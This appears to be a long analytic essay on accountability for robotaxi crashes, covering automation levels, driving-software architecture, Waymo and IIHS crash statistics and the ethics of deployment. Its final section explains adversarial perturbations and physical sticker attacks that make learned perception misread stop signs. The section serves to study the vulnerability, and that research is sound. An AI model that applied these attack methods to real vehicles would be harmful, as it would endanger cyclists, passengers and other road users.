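# Accountability for the decisions of autonomous vehicles, and how adversarial attacks change the moral case

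## How an automated vehicle decides, and who stands behind the decision

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that the service expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It also cites Waymo's own count of about 39 million miles driven without a human driver across the three cities in 2024. When a robotaxi hits someone, there is no driver to question first, so the search for someone to hold accountable spreads to engineers, companies and officials who were not at the scene.

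Defenders of automated vehicles usually rely on the crash-reduction argument, which holds that these vehicles deserve their place on the road because they cause fewer or milder crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymo cars, which suggests that they do. The argument normally includes a good-faith assumption that nobody is trying to make the vehicle fail, as do most accounts of who should answer for a crash. But a person can alter what a vehicle's sensors receive so that its software misreads the scene, and it is unclear how much of the argument or these accounts still holds when someone does.

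### Levels of automation

The engineering association SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization define the usual scale of automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. Most disputes about accountability concern Level 2 and Level 4.

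At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human is still the driver, who watches the road, supervises the system throughout, and responds to whatever it misses. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" needs this constant supervision despite its name, as *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes.

At Level 4, an automated driving system, meaning the car's driving hardware and software, performs the entire driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. These conditions, called the "operational design domain", may limit the system to certain streets, speeds, hours or kinds of weather. Unlike a Level 3 system, which also drives but needs a human ready to take over on request, a Level 4 system must handle its own failures. If a computing module breaks or the car reaches the edge of its permitted area, the system must bring the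 car to a stable stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. Because nobody needs to be ready to intervene, a person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger while the system is engaged, and may sleep.

A manufacturer assigns a level to express what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system. Similarly, a driver remains the driver even after they stop watching the road. An investigator can therefore use the level to establish who was supposed to be driving, but not how well the vehicle was driven. SAE International also avoids the popular word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced of these systems run on algorithms and follow users' commands, and so are not self-governing, which is what the word means in law.

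### From sensor to brake

In an ordinary case, a Level 4 car approaches a junction with a stop sign while a cyclist approaches from the right. In the classical, modular design, separate pieces of software handle the situation in turn.

The car first gathers data from its sensors. Cameras are cheap and give detailed images, but do poorly in low light. Lidar measures precise distances from the reflections of laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. Meanwhile, localisation software works out the car's position on a detailed digital map, which may already contain the stop sign.

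Perception turns this data into a description of the scene. Typically a neural network takes the camera image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" or "cyclist" and a confidence score. Other software finds objects in the lidar points. Sensor fusion reconciles the sensors, either by combining their raw data before detection or by matching up their detections afterwards. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Planning uses the car's position, the traffic rules and the cyclist's expected path to produce a trajectory, such as slowing from the current position, stopping at the line and waiting. Control converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands and keeps correcting any difference between the planned and actual motion.

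Much of this is learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, judge that AI predominates in localisation, perception (in which they include prediction) and planning, and matters somewhat less in control. An engineer may have written the rule that the car stops at stop signs, but is very unlikely to have written down what a stop sign looks like. Instead, the developers collected labelled images and trained the system to recognise stop signs from them.

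Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in the survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), describe a trust assumption between stages, in which each module relies on the correctness of the output before it. If perception misses a stop sign, the plan will not include a stop, and control will carry out that bad plan accurately. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a separate survey also titled *SoK*, argue that a corrupted sensor reading matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages and changes how the vehicle moves. A second sensor may contradict the first, or the misread object may be too far away to affect the plan.

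End-to-end designs do away with the strict chain of modules. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) criticizes the chain because errors accumulate from one module to the next, the modules have inconsistent objectives, and the whole scales badly to rare situations. It describes an end-to-end system as one that maps raw sensor data directly to a trajectory. The system learns to do so by imitating recorded driving or by trial and error with rewards. Such systems are opaque, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts among their significant challenges. At the junction, a network of this kind might slow the car correctly without representing the stop sign anywhere in a form an engineer could read.

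A newer family of designs adds language. A vision-language model is a network that handles images and text together, and a vision-language-action model also produces driving actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides these designs into single models that go straight from sensors to action and dual systems, in which a vision-language model reasons about the scene while a specialised module handles fast, low-level driving. Engineers can use language to question and instruct the system, but the words a model produces may not accurately describe what caused the car's actions.

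The systems on the road mix modular and end-to-end design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead on an otherwise clear road. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo trains the components together, so that corrections flow back through all of them, and in that sense the design is end-to-end as well as modular. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo likewise explains that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and that a system trained this way can still have parts.

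For accountability, a system's components matter more than its label. Waymo's engineers know what each component should do and can test it alone, for example by checking whether the perception component has listed every object in a scene. After a crash, an investigator can do the same. If the log lists the cyclist but omits the stop sign, the investigator can trace the fault to perception. A log that holds only a trajectory shows that the car did not stop, but not why.

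### The parties

Whether the car brakes at a junction depends on choices that many people made earlier, although no person makes the decision at the time. The developer builds and trains the automated driving system, selects its training data, and decides, for example, whether a stop sign on the map should outweigh a camera image without one. The manufacturer builds the vehicle. The fleet operator puts the cars into service, chooses where and when they run, and maintains them. The owner may be one of these companies, or a private person or leasing firm with no part in the driving.

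One company often fills several of these roles. Waymo develops its system and operates its fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes nearly 3,000 of the cars under federal investigation as company-owned. However, many of the cars are I-Paces made by Jaguar.

A remote assistant is a person in an office who advises a car that cannot resolve a situation alone. The assistant might draw a new path around roadworks, or confirm that the object in the lane is an empty bag. SAE International separates this from remote driving, in which a distant human steers or brakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven American firms about their remote assistants. Nearly all described them as advisers only, but Tesla stated that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven refused to disclose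 how often their assistants step in, and all gave assurances that the driving system would ignore dangerous advice.

The passenger picks a destination but has no role in operating the vehicle. Other road users, including the cyclist, bear part of the risk, and the system has to predict what they will do. Regulators decide whether the vehicles may run and on what terms, and demand information when things go wrong. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers, developers and operators, but not individual consumers, to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. There may also be an attacker who tries to make the vehicle fail.

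### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Calling one of these parties "responsible" for a crash can mean that it is morally responsible, accountable or liable. A party is morally responsible if it can fittingly be praised or blamed for an outcome. It is accountable if it must explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. It is liable if it has a legal duty to compensate for harm or, in criminal law, can be punished.

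A real incident helps to distinguish the three. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, concerns an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

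Suppose, though, that a car in this position had hit a child. Suppose also that the assistant had a clear picture but answered without looking at it, and that the car belonged to a leasing firm in a place where the law makes owners pay for injuries regardless of fault. The assistant would deserve blame for carelessness, but the fleet operator would still have to explain to the regulator why a single wrong answer was enough to set the car moving. The leasing firm would owe the child compensation, but paying it would not be evidence that the firm had done anything wrong.

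### The altered stop sign

In this invented case, unlike in the Austin incident, someone is trying to deceive the car. A person sticks small patches on a stop sign at a city junction, arranged so that a learned system misreads the sign but a human driver would still recognise it. A Level 4 robotaxi with a passenger in the back and no driver goes through the junction without stopping. It hits and injures a cyclist who had the right of way.

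Every stage after perception may have worked as designed. The planning stage received no stop sign, and control followed the plan. No remote assistant is to blame either, because a car requests assistance when it detects a situation it cannot manage, and a system that misreads a sign with high confidence detects no such situation. The person who placed the patches caused the failure but was not driving the car, even remotely. SAE International's definition of a remote driver excludes anyone who merely creates conditions that the system senses, and one of its examples is a police officer using a loudspeaker to tell traffic to disregard a stop sign. The developer chose how far map data could override the camera, and the operator sent the car down that street, but neither knew about the patches.

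## The argument that automated vehicles are justified by the crashes they prevent

Spelled out, the crash-reduction argument has four premises.

1. Human driving causes great harm.
2. Automated vehicles crash less than human drivers, or less severely.
3. The advantage will hold as fleets grow.
4. A net reduction in harm is enough to permit deployment.

Crash records can test claims about how safely human drivers and robotaxis have driven so far. They can only help forecast how safe larger fleets will be, and they cannot establish that a net reduction in crashes is enough to justify automated vehicles, because that is a moral claim. The argument also relies on the good-faith assumption, since almost all the recorded crashes were accidents rather than attacks.

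### The harm human drivers do

An estimated 36,640 people died in American motor-vehicle crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Much of this harm comes from behaviour that a machine could avoid. Federal figures in Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) show that 11,904 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 11,288 involved speeding, with some involving both.

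The opening premise is therefore hard to dispute, but the safety of human driving changes over time. The American road death rate fell from 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.02 in the first half of 2026. An automated fleet that only matched the drivers of 2021 would now be less safe than human drivers.

A fleet can also prevent crashes only on the miles it takes over, and so far those are few. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, while Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver from the start of the service to the end of June 2026. City-wide death totals are therefore no evidence of how well the cars drive, though critics often cite them. Streetsblog NYC (2026), for example, points out that crash deaths in San Francisco went from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But in 2023 Waymo's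 driverless cars covered about 6.5 million miles in Phoenix, while human drivers covered some 24 billion on the area's surface streets. The city's totals would look the same even if the robotaxis had prevented every crash they could. The totals are still a fair answer to anyone who says that robotaxis have already made a city safe.

### Whether the vehicles crash less

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Its July 2026 study, by Teoh and colleagues, covers July 2021 to December 2024, and most of the work went into making the crash records of robotaxis and human drivers comparable. A raw comparison would make almost any robotaxi look dangerous, because robotaxi companies had to report nearly every crash, even minor ones, to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report more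 than half of theirs to the police.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and two companies sometimes had to report the same event. General Motors, for instance, repeated each report from its subsidiary Cruise. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then discarded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also discarded two that had no usable description, which left 736.

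Next they read the narrative of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but generally not if a person complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable. To be cautious, they counted both groups, which came to 22% of the 736 crashes.

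A crash rate could be calculated only for Waymo, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo had 64 possibly reportable driverless crashes over about 50 million miles. Cruise had 41 in the same data, but without a mileage figure nobody can tell whether that is many or few.

| Area | Waymo driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
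|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The margin of error on the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes that injured someone was 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. The Austin result is very weak evidence because it is based on two crashes.

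This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about what a reasonable person would report, but they would have to be wrong about many incidents to erase Waymo's advantage. Before that final sorting, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, or more than 7 per million miles, which is well above the human rate. The researchers judged 308 of these too minor to report. To bring Waymo level with human drivers, they would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308, or 45%, with no errors in the other direction. If instead every incident they classed as a "maybe" was really a "no", Waymo's rate drops to 0.5 per million miles and its advantage grows to 88%.

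The study has less data on individual types of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two events. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The margin of error runs from about 60% fewer to nearly four times as many, so the study does not establish whether cyclists were safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers.

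Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. By the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than average human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. That is 841 fewer injury crashes, 55 of them serious. The mileage is also large enough to compare crashes that injured cyclists. Waymo's cars had nine, while the company's human benchmark predicts 65.

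A benchmark of this sort is an estimate, and in San Francisco the choice of benchmark greatly affects the result. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the San Francisco area is about 1.3. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Much of the rest probably reflects where the miles are driven. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense neighbourhoods where its cars spend their time, while the IIHS includes Oakland and other surrounding places where the cars did not run. Waymo's weighting is more sensible, but the company designed the method itself, and its correction for unreported crashes is a national average that may not fit any particular city. Even against the lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's cars injure people roughly 75% less often than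 human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% less often against Waymo's own benchmark.

The injury figures are harder to interpret because nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also down by 82%. This is a good answer, because it would be hard to explain such a drop by empty seats.

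These comparisons ignore fault for both automated and human-driven vehicles, so a robotaxi waiting at a red light counts as having crashed if someone drives into it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines fault in 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone drove into it from a different direction. In the most troubling of the remaining six, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked from 17 miles per hour to 6 before hitting a child near a school at drop-off time. It was under the speed limit, but a school zone with a lower limit began 40 feet away. The review relies on Waymo's own accounts of the crashes, which is a reason for some caution, although rear-end collisions are hard to misdescribe.

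The IIHS study found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This is evidence against the suspicion that automated cars get hit from behind more often because they brake oddly, but it isn't conclusive, because the margin of error just includes no difference.

### Counting deaths

The argument's defenders usually have deaths in mind, and deaths are much harder to count than injuries because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how much harder they are to count in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

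If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3. The operator of a fleet that has driven 3/*r* miles without a death can therefore say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below *r*. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Showing that a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers is harder still, and they calculated that it would require about 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

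At the 2025 rate of 1.10, the threshold is 273 million miles. Waymo's total was 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, up from the 170.7 million it had reported six months earlier, so it must have passed the threshold within days. At the lower rate for early 2026, the threshold is 294 million miles, which Waymo will have passed too.

But the formula requires that nobody has died. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles up to late August 2026, in all of which the Waymo was empty:

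- In San Francisco in January 2025 a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo in standing traffic. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then struck the rider and fled, as Boing Boing (2025) recounts from local reports.
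- In Dallas in August 2026 an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and he fell towards a Waymo in the opposite lane. In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police say that the Waymo then hit him, while the company says that he struck its left rear as it slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

As far as anyone has established, none of these crashes began with a mistake by the robotaxi. They still count, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. With two deaths, the number of miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 roughly doubles to about 570 million, and with three it rises to about 700 million.

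That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its vehicles. The tables in Teoh and colleagues' study allow a closer comparison. In and around the same four cities, human drivers on surface streets were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over its mileage through June 2026. It was involved in two, not counting the Dallas crash, which came later. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, a number that low would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also compares human driving up to 2024 with Waymo driving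 that mostly happened afterwards, on a different mix of streets.

A defender might prefer to count only the deaths that a robotaxi caused, which so far appear to be zero. The human rate would then also have to count only the deaths that the driver caused, and no reliable per-mile figures exist for those. Waymo itself says that it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. The evidence supports a large reduction in injuries, including serious ones, and a reasonable expectation that deaths will also fall.

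### Which human driver

All of these figures compare robotaxis with human drivers in general, including those who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that he wants a higher standard (*California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). One natural choice is a sober, attentive human driver.

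About 30% of American road deaths involve a driver over the alcohol limit. If those drivers account for very few of the miles driven, excluding them lowers the death rate from 1.10 to roughly 0.77 per 100 million miles. The distance automated vehicles would need to drive without a death to show that they are safer then rises from 273 million to about 390 million miles. For ordinary crashes, Waymo's rate in the IIHS study is less than a third of the average, so an attentive, sober driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match it. Such drivers may do so, but nobody can check, because police record how many crashes involve drunk drivers but not how many miles drunk drivers cover.

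Waymo avoids this problem by testing its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo ran these simulations on its own product, so they deserve less weight than the road data. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, examined whether robotaxis do well simply because they are new cars. Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower when compared only with those for recent models.

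The right baseline depends on the question. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs to know how they will affect its streets, and the drivers they replace will include bad ones. The average driver is therefore a suitable comparison, but a better one is the group of drivers who would otherwise have made the trips that people switch to robotaxis. For a late-night taxi service, that group might include unusually many drunk drivers or unusually many professionals. Someone injured by a robotaxi has a different question. The cyclist at the altered stop sign could fairly object that any sober person would have stopped, and showing that the car drives better than a drunk person does not answer that objection.

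The two baselines give different results because automated vehicles and human drivers make different kinds of errors. A car can do much better than the average driver by avoiding errors caused by alcohol and fatigue, and still make errors that almost no sober person would make. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

### Whether the advantage will last

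Crashes involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, while the number per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Total crashes can rise as a fleet grows even if each car is driving better. The argument holds as fleets expand only if the crash rate stays low in places, on roads and under software that the existing record does not cover.

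The most encouraging evidence comes from new cities. Austin's poor result in the IIHS study was based on about half a million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and counted 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Atlanta, a recent addition to the data, shows 87% fewer. Waymo's driving performance therefore seems to carry over to new cities. But *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and the safety figures cover only five. None of those five gets much snow, unlike Denver, where Waymo intends to open to the public before the end of 2026.

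The argument is weakest for freeways, because both Waymo's safety figures and the IIHS study leave them out, and crashes at higher speeds do more damage. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In May 2026 it suspended them because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) reports that freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed work zone near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else too.

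Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, so an injury rate does not count them. The regulator acted on a danger that had not yet caused a crash. It was probably right to, because workers on foot in a closed lane rely on every driver to stay out of it, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the latest failures came after Waymo had made corrections.

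Waymo's safety comparisons also miss some harm because they include only crashes in which something makes contact with its car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparisons would exclude this crash. Waymo uses the contact rule because police records treat human drivers the same way. Although the rule applies equally to both, it will leave out more of the harm involving robotaxis if they stop in strange places more often than people do.

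Software updates also make Waymo's crash rate harder to interpret. Waymo pools its miles from every version of its software, since splitting them up would leave too few for each version. The rate is therefore an average over several years of development, while the cars now on the road run the latest release. Updates are usually improvements, and the steady results since 2021 suggest that Waymo's have been. But an update also reaches thousands of vehicles at once. When one person misreads a construction sign, the next driver may well read it correctly, whereas three Waymos driving into the same closure are more like one driver making the same mistake three times. A long record of independent errors is a poor guide to the chance that many cars will make the same error.

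Waymo's safety record is not evidence that its competitors' vehicles are safe. In the IIHS data, 35% of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to be possibly reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab a day after the launch in Austin. Tesla withholds nearly all the important details of its crash reports and publishes too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate, so even people who accept the crash-reduction argument for Waymo have no reason yet to accept it for Tesla.

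Finally, cheap and convenient rides may add traffic, and the effect on crashes depends on what the new miles replace. Waymo argues that, with crashes down by more than 80% per mile, total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before robotaxis caused a net increase. That calculation is not quite right, because it leaves this out. If a robotaxi takes over a trip that someone would have driven, it could travel more than five times as far and still cause fewer injury crashes. If it takes over a bus ride or a walk, or drives around empty between customers, it may replace little or no human driving, so even a very safe mile adds some risk. The prediction that fleets will keep reducing harm therefore depends partly on how people will travel.

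### Whether fewer crashes are enough

The usual argument for deploying automated vehicles quickly, assuming their safety advantage lasts, comes from a second RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across hundreds of possible futures. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of them over the first decades. Waiting never saved more lives in the long run, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early deployment does better because slightly safer cars begin saving lives at once, and putting them on the road helps their makers improve them sooner. Waymo cites this result when asked why it does not wait until the technology is perfect.

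The reasoning is sound, given its assumptions, and it shows that choosing to wait also harms people. But one assumption is that somebody knows the car is 10% safer, and *Driving to Safety* had shown the year before that establishing even a 20% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule would in practice approve cars based on injury data, simulations and the manufacturer's claims, and some of those cars would turn out to be worse than human drivers. The gains from early release also depend on the public tolerating early mistakes. One death in 2018 helped to end Uber's programme, and the dragging of one pedestrian helped to end Cruise's.

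This objection is now much weaker for Waymo, whose advantage is far larger than 10%. If one accepts the company's benchmark, its vehicles have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles, so taking the present fleet off the road for six months would mean around 300 additional injury crashes. That is a serious harm, but far smaller than the loss of half a million lives, a figure that depends on automated vehicles taking over a large share of all driving.

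Another objection is that, even if the safety figures are right, many of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the cyclist beside it has not consented to its presence, and in many cases neither has the city. California state senator Dave Cortese complains in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that local officials have no power to regulate the service, and that the company is running a "tremendous risk" for the sake of fast growth.

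I think the demand for individual consent fails, because the cyclist never agreed to human drivers either. Everyone on a road endangers everyone else without asking, and nobody could drive if that required each person's consent. A sensible cyclist who could choose between two kinds of traffic would surely choose the one less likely to injure them.

The argument from prevented crashes is a weaker response to the demand that the public decide on automated vehicles. People accept ordinary traffic under rules that their representatives made and can change. A city that cannot refuse robotaxis or set terms for them has lost some of that control, even if its streets become safer.

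The reply also works only if the cyclist in particular is safer. If robotaxis cut a city's yearly injuries from 100 to 60 by sparing 50 people in cars but injuring ten more on bicycles, cyclists would have good reason to object, because more of them would be hurt for the sake of other people's safety and a company's revenue. The net reduction has to include the people who bear the risk, or at least must not put them in more danger.

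The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021) that it matters morally who created a dangerous situation. Someone who voluntarily and foreseeably endangers others, despite having reasonable alternatives, has a weaker complaint than a bystander if the harm falls on them. Merely choosing to ride in a self-driving vehicle typically puts a person in that position to some degree. So, other things being equal, the people who use the vehicles should bear the risk before bystanders do. To the extent that the vehicles cannot take such differences into account, Kauppinen sees a moral reason, though not a decisive one, to restrict them or keep them off the road.

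A defender can reply that if the passenger would otherwise have driven or hailed a human-driven taxi, choosing the robotaxi made the street less dangerous for everyone outside it, and it seems odd to hold that choice against the passenger. This is persuasive for trips that would have been made by car anyway, but it fails for a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus and who, for their own convenience, has put one more car next to the cyclist.

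Present evidence suggests that automated vehicles also benefit bystanders. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists, reductions at least as large as the overall improvement. The IIHS study had only three cyclist cases, too few to confirm the cyclist figure, so this part of the argument rests for now on the company's own benchmark.

Averages within a group can still hide new dangers. Baron describes a lawsuit by a woman who was badly hurt while cycling in San Francisco. She alleges that a Waymo pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and that a passenger opened a door into her path, despite a system meant to prevent that. Passengers in human-driven taxis also open doors into cyclists, but the lack of a driver to look back and tell the passenger to wait is new.

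Robotaxis also probably injure some people who would have been safe among human drivers, just as some people are unhurt today because a robotaxi replaced a drunk driver. The technology was not good for the people it injured, but before anyone knew who would be hurt, it lowered their chances of being hurt along with everyone else's. That is a respectable justification for a risk that people cannot avoid sharing. It holds only for the roads and vehicles where the risk has fallen, so a regulator can reasonably let Waymo continue operating on San Francisco's streets while keeping it off the freeway.

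## Adversarial perturbation of sensors and what it does to a whole vehicle

Crash records show how often robotaxis fail by accident. An attacker can try to cause a failure deliberately by finding an input that the car's software misreads and putting it in front of the car. Researchers have made individual pieces of driving software fail this way many times, but they have far less often made a complete vehicle move dangerously, because the rest of the car's systems may keep a false reading from causing harm.

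### What an adversarial perturbation is

Let *f* be a model that assigns a label to an image *x*. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker must change the label while keeping the size of the change to the image, written ‖δ‖, within a limit ε. Researchers might measure size as the largest change to any one pixel, and set the limit so low that a person would see no difference. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit", while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label.

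A simplified example shows why tiny changes to an image can matter. Suppose a network scores an image by multiplying each of its 150,000 colour values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but they also add up many small contributions, so a deliberately chosen change can affect the output far more than a random change of the same size.

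An attacker in the street cannot adjust every pixel, but can alter one part of the scene as strongly as they like. The altered image is then

x′ = (1 − m)x + ma,

where *m* equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and *a* is the patch's appearance. The limit now applies to the area of the change instead of its strength. The patch also has to keep working as the car approaches, since distance, angle and light differ in every frame. A physical attack therefore has a success rate across viewing conditions, whereas an attack on a single stored image simply works or fails.

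The same idea extends to light and signals. An attacker can project a pattern onto a sign, shine a laser at a camera, or send false pulses to a lidar or radar, within the limits of what their equipment can emit. Some of these deceptions would also work on software that doesn't use machine learning. For example, a mirror that deflects lidar pulses corrupts the measurement before any neural network processes it. It still counts here as an adversarial perturbation if someone placed it to make the car's learned software misread the scene.

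Several things besides adversarial perturbation can disrupt a vehicle. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats sudden weather, roadworks and breakdowns as road events, separate from attacks. Snow on a stop sign may hide it from the software as well as any patch could, but nobody put the snow there deliberately. Software intrusion changes the vehicle's own code or data, whereas a perturbation leaves the software as the developer shipped it. Vandals who uproot a stop sign hide it from human drivers too. A person who blocks a robotaxi by standing in front of it relies on the car detecting them correctly.

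These categories overlap in borderline cases. Graffiti that happens to confuse a network has the same effect on the car as a patch designed to confuse it, so only evidence about the person who made the marking can distinguish the two.

### From stickers to production cars

Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made the altered stop sign famous by putting black and white stickers on a real one. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that their target network mistook the sign for a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

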